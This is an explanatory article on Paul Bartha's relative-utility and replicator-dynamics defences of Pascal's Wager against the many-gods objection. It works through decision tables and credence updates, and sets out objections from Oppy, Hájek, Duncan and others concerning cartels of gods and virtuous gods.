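# Bartha's replicator-dynamics reply to the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager

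## The many-gods objection and Bartha's first answer, up to 2007

The philosopher Paul Bartha's replicator-dynamics reply, published in *Many gods, many wagers* (2012), defends Pascal's Wager against the many-gods objection. In his model, a person takes the Wager repeatedly until their credences in the rival gods (subjective probabilities from 0 to 1) settle. Each time, they revise these credences by a rule from evolutionary game theory. The model needs a way of handling infinite value, which Bartha had worked out in 2007 and had already used for a first, incomplete answer to the objection.

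### The Wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, made the argument in the *Pensées*, an unfinished collection of notes. He argued that belief in God is the best bet, even for someone who thinks God's existence very unlikely. He did not try to prove that God exists. Since people can't usually believe at will, "wagering for God" means taking steps likely to produce belief, such as Pascal's suggestions of taking holy water and having masses said. Doing anything else, including ignoring the question, counts as wagering against.

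Decision theorists put a choice like this in a table, with a row for each available act and a column for each way the world might be. Each cell holds a utility, a number for how much the person values that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* entry has the standard version:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

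The three f's are finite, and their exact values don't matter. This table is the argument's first premise. The second is that a rational person has some positive, non-infinitesimal credence q that God exists. The third is that a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, we multiply each utility in its row by the credence for that column and add the results.

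- Wager for God: q × ∞ + (1 − q) × f1 = ∞
- Wager against God: q × f2 + (1 − q) × f3 = something finite

So the rational person wagers for God. The result is the same whether q is one half or one in a billion, because any positive number times infinity is infinity.

### Rival gods

Denis Diderot pointed out in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well this way. If someone gives a small positive credence to a god who sends only Muslims to paradise, wagering for that god also has infinite expected utility. James Cargile showed in 1966 that such candidates are easy to invent, since for each real number x we can imagine a god who likes contemplating x more than doing anything else. J. L. Mackie pointed out in 1982 that the one saving church might be that of the Anabaptists or the Mormons. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, adds the example of a god who insists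 on purple slippers indoors.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* explain, a rival god makes trouble for the Wager only if it offers an infinite reward, because otherwise belief in a god who does will have greater expected utility. Odin probably fails this condition. The routes to salvation also have to exclude one another. If Cargile's gods would save anyone whose belief was sound in other respects, nobody would need to know their favourite numbers to be saved.

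Defenders of the Wager mostly responded by trying to shorten the list of possible gods. Jeff Jordan, for instance, argued that people may ignore gods with no living tradition behind them. Pasternack objects that this will do little to persuade the atheists and agnostics Pascal meant to reach, and that many traditional beliefs turned out to be false, such as the belief that demons cause disease. Even if Jordan is right, several religions have living traditions, so his version of the Wager supports theism over atheism but leaves the choice among those religions open.

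In 1994 George Schlesinger proposed a simpler rule, that when several bets all have infinite expected utility, one should choose the bet most likely to win. Roy Sorensen called the rule ad hoc, though it sounds like common sense. He had a point, because the usual case for maximizing expected utility doesn't support an extra rule for breaking infinite ties.

### The coin toss

The same arithmetic causes a second problem, which arises even with only one god. Someone could toss a fair coin and wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails, a plan philosophers call a mixed strategy. Its expected utility is ½ × ∞ + ½ × (something finite), which is ∞, so on Pascal's premises it is exactly as good as wagering for God outright.

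Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made versions of this point in the 1980s, and Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, pushed it much further. A lottery ticket can replace the coin. So can going for a beer, since there is some positive chance that the drinker ends up wagering for God anyway, and even a devil-worshipper has that chance. Every act then has infinite expected utility. This makes the Wager invalid, because someone could grant Pascal all three premises and still have no more reason to wager for God than to do anything else.

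This problem has the same source as the many-gods objection. An infinite prize multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so the size of that probability makes no difference, whether it is the credence in a particular god or the chance of heads. A remedy that makes probabilities matter again when the prize is infinite should therefore help with both.

Hájek considered several such remedies and thought they all had serious drawbacks. One is to replace ∞ with ω, an infinite number in John Conway's system of surreal numbers. Half of ω is less than ω, so wagering outright is now better than tossing the coin. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, so salvation could be better than it is, whereas Pascal held that it was the best thing possible ("if you gain, you gain all"). Hájek turned this into a dilemma for every version of the Wager. If multiplying the value of salvation by a probability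 makes no difference, the argument is invalid. If multiplying and adding both make a difference, something could be better than salvation, even vastly better. Pascal needs a value that shrinks when multiplied by a probability but doesn't grow when something is added to it, and Hájek thought this seemed impossible.

Some philosophers would give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, report the view of Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is plainly better than a 0.1 chance, and that this is much more certain than the claim about salvation. Bartha tried to keep both claims.

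### Measuring salvation by ratios

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives salvation no utility of its own. He assigns only ratios between outcomes.

The zero on an ordinary utility scale is arbitrary, as it is on a temperature scale, so "three times as good" means nothing without a chosen starting point. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 10, a second outcome 20 and a third 40. Measured from the worst, the third is worth (40 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 3 times the second. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change this ratio. Bartha writes U(A, B; Z) for the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base-point Z, which can be any outcome that is no better than A or B.

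The ratios come from preferences between gambles. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to Z. If a one-in-three chance of A, with Z otherwise, is just as good to them as B for certain, then B is worth a third of A, measured from the base-point Z. A has infinite utility relative to B, from the same base-point, if every gamble with a positive chance of A, and Z otherwise, is at least as good as B. Despite the name, this definition refers only to preferences between gambles.

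Bartha admits that this definition limits the Wager. Anyone who gives salvation infinite relative utility already prefers even the smallest chance of it to any earthly prize, so the Wager cannot persuade people who lack that preference. Pascal can use it only to show that his own preferences make sense, which is much less than he wanted. This limit matters less for the many-gods objection, because the objector also takes the infinite rewards for granted.

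Next come the axioms. The standard justification for maximizing expected utility is a theorem about people whose preferences obey certain rules:

- they can rank all outcomes consistently;
- they think a gamble improves when a better prize replaces a worse one;
- they think it improves when the better prize becomes more likely;
- they judge a gamble whose prizes are further gambles by its overall probabilities;
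- they obey Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Edward McClennen objected in 1994 that an infinite utility violates some of these rules, so that Pascal's first premise undercuts his third. With ∞ in the table, improving a prize or its chances can make no difference to a gamble's value, and Continuity fails as well. Hájek and Jackson explain why Continuity fails by imagining a gamble that yields either salvation or nothing, with a dial that controls the chance of salvation. The gamble is better than a dollar at every setting above zero and worse than a dollar at zero, so no setting makes the two equal.

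Bartha drops Continuity and keeps the other four. He then proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the average of the relative utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This holds even when some ratios are infinite, and it gives the Wager a new third premise, "maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome."

### The table of ones and zeros

The best outcome in Pascal's table is salvation. Relative to itself it is worth 1. Every earthly outcome is worth 0 relative to it.

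| | God exists (q) | God does not exist (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 |

Wagering for God now scores q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, and wagering against scores 0. Any mixed strategy that leads to wagering for God with probability p scores p × q, which is less than the outright wager scores. With q at 0.01, for example, the outright wager scores 0.01 and the coin toss scores 0.005.

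The comparison has to be with the best outcome, salvation. Measuring outcomes against a pleasant secular life instead would make salvation worth ∞ again, and the coin toss would tie with the wager. The comparison with salvation does reduce all earthly differences to 0, a feature that Jordan Howard Sobel had criticized in similar proposals. Bartha replies that these differences remain in the ratios between one earthly outcome and another, although they don't help to pick the best act.

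Bartha uses ratios to answer Hájek's dilemma. A half chance of salvation is worth half as much as salvation, so multiplication makes a difference. Nobody can add 1 to the value of salvation, because that value is not a number. Hájek could still ask why there shouldn't be a further reward infinitely better than salvation. Bartha answers that ratios leave this open, and that a person can consistently take salvation to be the best reward. That seems enough to escape the dilemma as Hájek stated it, although it shows only that Pascal's view of salvation is coherent.

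### Two gods

Suppose there are two possible gods, A with credence q1 and B with credence q2. Each rewards its own followers, and the rewards are equal.

| | A exists (q1) | B exists (q2) | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wager for B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wager against all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are q1, q2 and 0. If q1 is 0.03 and q2 is 0.01, the person should wager for A. Tossing a coin between the two gods scores 0.02, which is worse than wagering for A outright. This is Schlesinger's tie-breaker, except that it now follows from the theory. Pascal also no longer has to insist that every rival god has zero probability, as long as he finds his own god the most probable. The method works for any finite number of such gods.

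### Better heavens

So far the rewards have been equal, but an objector will want to introduce a god who offers a greater one. Bartha imagines two gods, Argle and Bargle, who both offer an unending life. Every moment of Argle's holds a large but finite happiness, while every moment of Bargle's is infinitely happy. The case raises the question of whether a person should wager for Bargle, however improbable Bargle is.

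It depends on the utility of Bargle's heaven relative to Argle's, measured from an earthly base-point. For this ratio to be infinite, a person certain of Argle's heaven would have to give it up for a one-in-a-trillion chance of Bargle's, and almost certainly get an ordinary mortal life instead. Few people would do this. Bartha therefore suggests the Parallax Postulate: if an outcome looks infinitely good from the base-point, then any better outcome has a utility of 1 relative to it. The rule applies only to outright outcomes, not to gambles, because a half chance of heaven must still be worth half of heaven. The name comes from the astronomical effect in which nearby stars shift against the background as the earth goes round the sun. Very distant stars keep their places relative to one another, even if some are much farther away than others.

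With the postulate, both heavens have a relative utility of 1, so it is better to wager on the more probable god. If Bargle's heaven is instead infinitely better than Argle's, Argle's has a utility of 0 relative to Bargle's, and it is better to wager on Bargle at any positive credence. This would seriously affect the many-gods problem, because anyone could invent a god who is less likely than Pascal's but a better wager, simply by giving that god an infinitely better heaven, and could then outdo the invented god in the same way.

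Bartha considers the postulate prudent advice, not a requirement of rationality. He allows that an angel who already enjoyed the lesser immortality, and so had less to lose, could reasonably choose Bargle. He also calls an infinite ratio the only real alternative to 1, but this seems hasty, because his definitions permit a ratio of 2 for someone who would swap Argle's heaven for an even chance of Bargle's. Such a person should choose Bargle whenever Bargle is more than half as probable as Argle.

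If each god also damns everyone who wagers for the other or for neither, the ordinary expected utility calculation gives ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Bartha makes damnation the base-point. By the postulate, heaven and an ordinary life then both count as 1, because nobody would risk hell to move from one to the other. Wagering for Argle scores 1 − q2 and wagering for Bargle scores 1 − q1, so wagering for the more probable god is again the better choice.

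If Bargle instead saves everyone, every entry in Bargle's column is 1, so wagering for Argle scores 1 while wagering for Bargle still scores 1 − q1. Wagering for Argle is better even with a credence of 0.001 in Argle and 0.5 in Bargle. As Bartha puts it, "Nice gods finish last." The rule of backing the more probable god therefore holds only when the gods treat outsiders alike. A jealous god, who rewards all and only those who wager for it, beats a universalist god, who rewards everyone, given any positive credence in the jealous god.

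### Where the credences come from

All of these verdicts depend on the person's credences, and the 2007 theory doesn't specify what those should be. By the same arithmetic, someone with a credence of 0.02 in Pascal's god and 0.05 in a god who rewards only atheists should be an atheist. Bartha concedes this, and he concedes the same for "X-theology", Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober's hypothesis that atheists go to heaven and theists to hell whether or not God exists. He finds the result "not very troublesome", since the Wager still works for people with suitable credences, and theists and atheists can coexist in peace. Pascal would probably have been more troubled, because he wanted an argument that reached nearly everybody, whatever they thought the odds were.

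The theory also can't break ties. If two gods are equally probable and equally generous, it ranks both above atheism but neither above the other. It doesn't apply to Cargile's gods, one for every real number, because Bartha's test covers only finitely many possibilities.

In a later essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Bartha called the advice to back the most probable god "at least a partial response" to the objection. By then he had also stopped treating the credences as fixed. Wagering for a god means taking steps that tend to produce belief in it, so a person who acts on the table of ones and zeros should expect q1 and q2 to have changed by the time they draw up the next table.

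## The 2012 model: how credences are revised and where they settle

In 2007 Bartha asked which god a person should wager for, given their current credences. In *Many gods, many wagers* he asks which credences the person could keep if they went on wagering. Bartha (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, argues that if doubt remains after someone has wagered, their credences should keep changing until they reach an equilibrium. In his essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, he writes that any credence in God strictly between 0 and 1 is unstable.

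This account of the 2012 model is based on Bartha's essay and on the philosopher Graham Oppy's detailed description in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018).

### Replicator dynamics

Biologists use replicator dynamics to model how the mix of types in a population changes when some types reproduce faster than others. To get a type's next share of the population, they multiply its present share by its payoff, here the number of offspring per member, and divide by the population's average payoff. Suppose two types each make up half of a population, and one leaves three offspring per member while the other leaves one. The average is 2, so the shares become ½ × 3 ÷ 2 = ¾ and ½ × 1 ÷ 2 = ¼. Types with above-average payoffs gain share, and types with below-average payoffs lose it. A type with no members stays at zero.

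In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) used the same mathematics to model how people deliberate. An undecided person assigns each available act a probability that they will choose it. They calculate each act's expected utility, compare it with the average for their present state of indecision, and raise the probability of acts that are above the average.

Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, works through a game in which one player has made a threat and the other can comply or defy. The threatener can then carry out the threat or back down. Both players start with a probability of ½ for each of their options. For the threatener, carrying out the threat is worth 0.5 and backing down 0.75, so the average is 0.625. The probability of backing down therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ 0.625 = 0.6. Each player can reconstruct the other's reasoning, so both recalculate. After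 six rounds, the probability of backing down is 0.982 and the probability of defiance is 0.895.

Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a lecture course with one session on Skyrms's book, explains why the players don't simply pick the best act after one calculation. Deliberating can produce new information that changes the expected utilities, and a person who thinks this might change their decision ought to keep deliberating.

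This reason doesn't transfer neatly to the Wager. Harper's players learn something about each other in every round, whereas a person who wagers for a god learns nothing new about whether that god exists. Their credence changes because they have acted in ways that produce belief. Bartha borrows Skyrms's mathematics, but he needs a separate reason to apply it to credences about what the world is like.

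### The updating rule

Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, S1 to Sn, one of which may be that there is no god. Each possibility Si has a credence pi and exactly one wager, Wi. The expected relative utility of that wager, U(Wi), comes from a table of ones and zeros like those Bartha used in 2007. The average for all the wagers, weighted by the credences, is

Û = p1 × U(W1) + … + pn × U(Wn)

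and the new credence in each possibility is

pi′ = pi × U(Wi) ÷ Û.

Bartha's rule has the same form as Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Bayes's theorem multiplies the old credence in a hypothesis by how probable the hypothesis made the evidence, then divides by an average. Bartha's rule uses expected utility in place of that probability.

The assumption of one wager per possibility matters because pi is both the person's credence that Si is true and the weight of the wager Wi in the average. An act that belongs to no possibility, such as tossing a coin between two gods, has no pi, so the calculation excludes it.

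Bartha uses this formula to test credences, on the principle that someone facing a Pascalian decision should hold only credences that would survive repeated updating. He doesn't claim that anybody's beliefs follow the formula exactly. Oppy reports that Bartha regards it as one of a large family of rules that would give similar results.

### A jealous god against a universalist god

In the simplest contest, a jealous god has credence p and a universalist god has the rest.

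| | Jealous god exists (p) | Universalist god exists (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for the jealous god | 1 | 1 |
| Wager for the universalist god | 0 | 1 |

Oppy works this case in symbols. The numbers here and in the next two contests are not his, but they follow from the rule. With a credence of ½ in each god, the wagers score 1 and ½, and the average is ¾. The new credence in the jealous god is ½ × 1 ÷ ¾ = ⅔. The next three updates raise it to 6/7, 42/43 and 1806/1807.

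The jealous god beats the universalist god because wagering for the jealous god is never worse and is sometimes better. This was already a reason to wager for the jealous god in Bartha's 2007 account, but there the person's credence in the universalist god stayed fixed, whereas in the 2012 model it shrinks towards zero.

The process can be slow. A credence of 0.001 in the jealous god takes about a thousand updates to reach ½. Almost all the credence starts in the universalist god, who rewards both wagers, so the two wagers score nearly the same at first.

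### Two jealous gods

Suppose instead that both gods are jealous, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Each wager's score is now the credence in its own god, so the average score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The larger credence rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.692, and then to 0.835 and 0.962. The odds square at each step, so 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4 and then 81 to 16.

A small lead is enough to bring one god's credence close to 1. If the credences start at 0.51 and 0.49, the larger reaches 0.994 after seven updates. Two gods with exactly ½ each would stay tied, but any change, however small, would send one credence towards 1. The 2007 theory gave no way to choose between equally probable gods, and neither does the new model, although it does imply that nobody is likely to stay evenly divided for long.

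The winner therefore depends on the person's starting credences. Diderot's imam, who starts with Islam ahead, would end up a convinced Muslim, and a Catholic would end up a convinced Catholic. Bartha accepts this. Sober has a similar model, in which a person revises both their credence in God and their view of whom God would reward, and the end point again depends on the starting point. According to Bartha's essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, one possible end point in this model is stable atheism.

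Harper uses a second game to show why this dependence is a worry. If the players start with equal probabilities for all their acts, the dynamics lead them to an equilibrium that Harper argues rational players would reject. He concludes that the approach needs some way of criticizing starting points. Bartha's model also needs one if it is meant to recommend a particular god, but not if it is only meant to show that the Wager recommends *some* god to each person.

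### Two jealous gods and no god

Pascal's intended reader thinks there is probably no god. Suppose this reader gives a credence of 0.01 to one jealous god, 0.005 to another, and 0.985 to there being no god.

| | Old credence | Score of its wager | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous god A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Jealous god B | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| No god | 0.985 | 0 | 0 |

The average score is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.005 + 0.985 × 0 = 0.000125. Dividing by such a small number greatly increases the credences in the two gods, while the credence in atheism falls to 0 because neither god rewards it. After one update, someone who was 98.5% sure that there is no god is certain that there is one. With a single jealous god, any positive credence in that god rises to 1 in one update.

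Nobody's beliefs work like this, and Bartha doesn't need them to. Skyrms also studied a gentler rule, the Nash dynamic, which Pacuit sets out with an adjustable "index of caution". Applied to the same three credences with the index at 1, it lowers "no god" only from 0.985 to 0.971 and raises god A from 0.01 to about 0.020. The credences still move in the same direction, and god A still wins in the end. So the sudden conversion comes from the particular formula, while the eventual loss of atheism comes from the zeros in the table.

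### When credences settle

An equilibrium is a set of credences that the updating rule leaves unchanged. This is a weak condition. Credence 1 in the universalist god meets it even when the decision table includes the jealous god, because the rule can never raise a credence of 0. Credence ½ in each of two jealous gods also meets it.

In a stable equilibrium, the credences return to where they were after any small change. Neither of those examples is stable. If the believer in the universalist god gives the jealous god a credence of 0.001, that credence gradually rises to 1. Credence 1 in the jealous god is stable, because a small credence in the universalist god shrinks back to 0.

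In a strongly stable equilibrium, the credences return to their equilibrium values even when the small change gives some credence to a possibility that wasn't in the table. Oppy reports that Bartha makes strong stability the test for acceptable credences in a Pascalian decision. The rest of Bartha's gods show why he wanted such a demanding test. In this table, a god's followers are the people who wager for it.

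| Type of god | Rewards its own followers? | Rewards other gods' followers? |
|---|---|---|
| Jealous | Yes | No |
| Universalist | Yes | All |
| Nice | Yes | Some |
| Perverse | No | Some |
| Very perverse | No | All |
| Indifferent | No | No |

### The perverse god, the nice god and no god

To illustrate why strong stability is needed, Oppy gives the example of a perverse god and a nice god who both reward people who wager for neither of them.

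| | Perverse god exists | Nice god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for the perverse god | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wager for the nice god | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wager for no god | 1 | 1 | 0 |

He concludes that full credence in "no god" is the only stable equilibrium here. This would be a problem for Pascal, since the Wager would then favour atheism. As Oppy explains it, Bartha responds that the result depends on a short list of gods. If we add more nice and perverse gods who reward one another's followers but not atheists, "no god" stops being stable. A person's final credences shouldn't depend on which gods happen to be in the table, so Bartha requires them to remain stable when new gods are added.

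The arithmetic doesn't support Oppy's verdict. If each possibility starts with a credence of ⅓, the three wagers score 0, ⅓ and ⅔, and the average is ⅓. After one update, the perverse god has a credence of 0, the nice god still has ⅓, and "no god" has ⅔. The other two wagers then both score ⅓, which is also the average, so the credences stop changing and "no god" never reaches 1. Oppy's formula for its new credence leaves out the old credence, which the rule includes as a factor. With the same starting credences, his version would give "no god" a credence of 2.

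The frozen credences are an equilibrium but not a stable one, because if the person moves a little credence from "no god" to the nice god, that credence stays there. Full credence in "no god" is not a stable equilibrium either, because every wager then scores 0 and the rule requires dividing by zero. This table therefore has no stable equilibrium, so it can't show that stability is too weak a test.

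Full credence in the universalist god is stable in a smaller table, where the only rival is a very perverse god and each starts with credence ½. Wagering for the universalist god scores 1 whichever god exists, while wagering for the very perverse god scores only as much as the credence in the universalist god. Credence in the universalist god therefore rises from ½ to ⅔, ¾, ⅘ and so on towards 1, and it returns towards 1 after any small disturbance. Once a jealous god enters with any positive credence, the universalist god loses, as before. Bartha was right that stability alone lets in gods who survive only because nobody has thought of their competitors.

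### Why the survivor is jealous

Suppose someone has all their credence in one god, G, and an objector introduces a second god with a tiny credence. Whether belief in G survives depends on how G treats people.

If G is jealous, its high credence survives the updates. Suppose G has a credence of 0.99 and all other possibilities share 0.01. Wagering for G scores at least 0.99. Any other wager scores at most 0.01, because G gives nothing to people who wager for anyone else. The odds against the rivals were 99 to 1, and after one update they are at least 9,801 to 1. The same reasoning applies to any jealous god with more than half of the credence, however generous the rivals are to one another's followers.

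If G doesn't reward its own followers, it can't keep its credence. The objector introduces a jealous god with a credence of, say, 0.001. Wagering for G now scores 0 and wagering for the jealous god scores at least 0.001, so all the credence moves to the jealous god in one step.

If G rewards its own followers but also those of some other gods, the objector introduces a jealous god whose followers G would reward. Wagering on either god does equally well if G exists, but wagering on the jealous god does better if the jealous god exists. Credence in G then slowly declines, as it did for the universalist god. This argument assumes that G rewards the followers of at least one jealous god, which a universalist god does by definition but a nice god might not.

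### Bartha's conjecture

On the strength of these results, Bartha made what Oppy calls a bold conjecture. It has four conditions:

1. we can assign positive probability to the existence of gods;
2. we can make sense of infinite utility;
3. we can be justified in revising our beliefs for practical reasons;
4. we can give a valid formulation of Pascal's original argument.

Bartha conjectures that if all four hold, the many-gods objection "poses no additional threat." Draper (2013), reviewing *Probability in the Philosophy of Religion*, the volume in which the chapter appeared, restates the thesis as the claim that the problems rival gods create either can be solved or were already present with only one god.

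Bartha used the theory of relative utility to meet the second and fourth conditions. The third matters more in 2012 than in 2007, because the updating rule consists entirely of revising credences for practical reasons. Bartha can answer that Pascal needed this condition anyway, but Pascal needed only the claim that it can be reasonable to try to acquire a belief. Bartha's rule needs the more specific claim that credences should grow in proportion to how well their wagers do, and somebody could accept the first claim without the second.

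The conjecture also depends on which new gods the objector may introduce. If every logically possible god counted, the list would be endless. Bartha's example comes from the philosopher Richard Gale, who imagined a god who rewards all and only the believers who step on exactly one sidewalk crack in their lives, another who requires two cracks, and so on forever. Bartha says we can't always infer that a god has a positive probability from its logical possibility alone. A new god has to be "in the neighbourhood" of those already under discussion. But anyone who gives a positive credence to one of Bartha's types of god should be willing to give at least a tiny credence to the others.

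This restriction helps Bartha because it keeps the table finite, as his rule requires, and obliges a believer in a universalist god to include a jealous god. But he needs a principled way to say where the neighbourhood ends, and the phrase itself doesn't supply one. An objector could reasonably ask why a very perverse god, who rewards everyone except its own followers, is a closer neighbour than a cartel.

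Bartha himself was unsure whether gods of other types could take part in a strongly stable equilibrium, and he admitted that this left room for "a remnant of the many-gods objection". His caution seems justified by one of Oppy's tables, which has thirteen possibilities: a jealous god, an indifferent god, a universalist god, a very perverse god, four nice gods, four perverse gods and no god. Oppy reports that full credence in the jealous god is its only stable equilibrium. But one of the nice gods rewards only its own followers and those of two rivals, the very perverse god and one perverse god. Both rivals reward the nice god's followers and not their own, so wagering for the nice god always does at least as well as wagering for either of them. If the nice god has a credence of 0.9 and each rival has 0.05, one update raises the nice god's credence to about 0.905, and it keeps rising towards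 1.

If the jealous god starts with only a small credence, it can't displace this nice god, because the nice god gives nothing to the jealous god's followers. Full credence in the nice god is therefore stable. It is also strongly stable if the nice god would not reward any newcomer's followers. That is a strange policy for a god, but no stranger than the very perverse god's.

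## Objections and revisions since 2012

Most of the debate about the 2012 model took place in *Pascal's Wager*, a 2018 Cambridge University Press book edited by Bartha and Pasternack. In his chapter, Bartha argues that the dynamic approach answers some complex versions of the many-gods objection but also raises new challenges. The book's index lists nice cartels, perverse cartels and a virtuous god among that chapter's topics, so he knew of several of the problems below.

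The fullest criticism is Oppy's chapter, *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, though Oppy calls Bartha's approach the best treatment of infinity available to defenders of the Wager. Oppy takes his table of thirteen possibilities to support Bartha, although he overlooks the exclusive nice god. He also suggests a simpler requirement than strong stability, that the table include every relevant type of god from the start, with no lopsided pattern of rewards among the nice and perverse gods. His objections are about which gods are relevant and whether credences need to be stable at all.

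### Jealous cartels

In a jealous cartel, each god rewards all and only the people who wager for some member of the group. Oppy describes such a god's attitude as "near enough is good enough". His example has a lone jealous god, a cartel of two, a very perverse god and a universalist god.

| | Lone jealous god | Cartel god 1 | Cartel god 2 | Very perverse god | Universalist god |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
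| Wager for the lone jealous god | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wager for cartel god 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wager for cartel god 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wager for the very perverse god | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wager for the universalist god | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If each god starts with a credence of 0.2, the wagers score 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, and the average is 0.56. Oppy reports that the cartel wins from this starting point, and the updating rule gives these figures:

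| Credence in | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 4 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone jealous god | 0.2 | 0.214 | 0.158 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Each cartel god | 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.386 | 0.471 | 0.498 |
| Very perverse god | 0.2 | 0.071 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Universalist god | 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.053 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The cartel wins because someone who wagers for either member gets the reward if either exists, so the members' credences add together. The lone jealous god can therefore lose even when it is the most probable god in the table. If it has a credence of 0.4 and each cartel god has 0.3, the contest runs the same way as the earlier one between two jealous gods at 0.6 and 0.4, with the cartel at 0.6. Oppy adds that the larger the cartel, the fewer starting points lead to the lone jealous god.

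Full credence in the cartel is not a stable equilibrium. Suppose a person has a credence of ½ in each of two cartel gods, and something shifts these credences to 0.51 and 0.49. Both wagers still score 1, so the credences stay there instead of returning to ½. Oppy calls such an equilibrium "quasi-stable", since a small change only moves the person to a nearby equilibrium within the same cartel. He asks why anyone should insist on more stability than this.

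It's hard to see how Bartha could answer this. If we replace the two cartel gods with a single entry, "some member of the cartel exists", full credence in that entry *is* stable. The difference between stable and quasi-stable here depends only on how finely we list the gods. Bartha could accept this and treat a cartel as a jealous god with several names, but the Wager would then support a family of religions, which is less than Pascal wanted.

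Bartha has a better reply if the cartel's members really do reward the followers of any god similar enough to themselves. A newcomer could then be similar enough for the members to reward its followers, while rewarding only its own. Wagering for the newcomer always scores 1, while wagering for a member scores 1 minus the credence in the newcomer. The newcomer's credence therefore grows from 0.01 to 0.0101 after one update and eventually approaches 1, just as a jealous god's does against a universalist god. A cartel can only prevent this if its members refuse to reward the followers of gods who don't reward theirs.

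Another difficulty Oppy sees with cartels is that the best size for one seems to be infinite. An infinite cartel would need an infinite table, so the infinities that relative utilities were supposed to remove would return. He concludes only that wagering for a cartel is no worse than wagering for a lone jealous god, not that anyone should do it.

### Perverse cartels

Oppy also suggests, in a single sentence and without a calculation, that a cartel of perverse gods who reward only each other's followers might pass Bartha's test. The calculation that follows is not his or Bartha's, but it uses only the updating rule. Take two such gods:

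| | God A exists (p) | God B exists (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for A | 0 | 1 |
| Wager for B | 1 | 0 |

If a person's credence is p in A and 1 − p in B, wagering for A scores 1 − p and wagering for B scores p, so the average weighted by credence is 2p(1 − p). The new credence in A is p(1 − p) ÷ [2p(1 − p)], which is ½ for any p other than 0 or 1. A person who starts with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 reaches ½ and ½ in one update.

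Adding a jealous god with a credence of 0.01 leaves 0.495 each for A and B. Wagering on the jealous god scores 0.01, because neither A nor B rewards that god's followers, while wagering on A or B scores 0.495. One update cuts the jealous god's credence to about 0.0002, and it keeps falling towards 0 while A and B return to ½ each. Other newcomers do no better, since A and B give nothing to their followers either. The pair therefore meets Bartha's definition of a strongly stable equilibrium. A jealous god could displace it only by starting with a credence above one third.

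This objection seems more damaging than the jealous cartel because it needs no change to Bartha's definitions. Both gods are perverse gods of the kind he already allows, so he can't dismiss them as too unlike the gods under discussion.

Bartha could reply that a believer in this pair has only an even chance of salvation by their own credences, whereas a believer in a jealous god is certain of it. But strong stability ignores this difference, so he would have to add a separate condition that favours equilibria with higher scores. Larger perverse cartels also score nearly as high as the jealous god. If ten gods each reward the followers of the other nine, the credences settle at 0.1 each and every wager scores 0.9. The extra condition also would not rule out jealous cartels, whose followers score 1.

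### Gods who reward people for not wagering

In The Philosophers' Magazine, Bartha quotes William James's remark in The Will to Believe that if we were in God's place, we might enjoy denying the reward to people who believe out of calculation. Oppy uses a similar idea to describe a possible god, a virtuous god who rewards properly motivated virtue but never rewards acts that ultimately rest on a Pascalian calculation of expected utility.

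Suppose someone has a credence of 0.02 in a jealous god, 0.05 in the virtuous god and 0.93 in there being no god. Wagering for the jealous god scores 0.02, wagering for the virtuous god scores 0, and virtuously refusing to wager scores 0.05. Under the 2007 theory, this person should refuse. The 2012 rule doesn't apply, because it requires exactly one wager for each possibility, and refusing to wager isn't a way of coming to believe in any of them.

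Oppy himself suspects a paradox. Someone who refuses to wager because refusing has the higher score is still calculating, so the virtuous god won't reward them. That seems right, and it means that nobody can win this reward by choosing the option with the highest score. But it doesn't give someone who already refuses on principle any reason to start wagering.

Duncan (2018), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Defeat, Then a Resurrection*, discusses a "skeptic-favoring god" who avoids the paradox by saving non-theists and annihilating theists, whatever their motives. Duncan gives salvation an arbitrarily large finite value and finds that Christian belief is then a better bet than non-theism only if a god who favours Christians is more probable than one who favours sceptics. Duncan argues that a responsible person shouldn't think it is, partly because the New Testament is weak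 testimony. The Gospels contradict one another in places and were written decades after the events by people who were not eyewitnesses.

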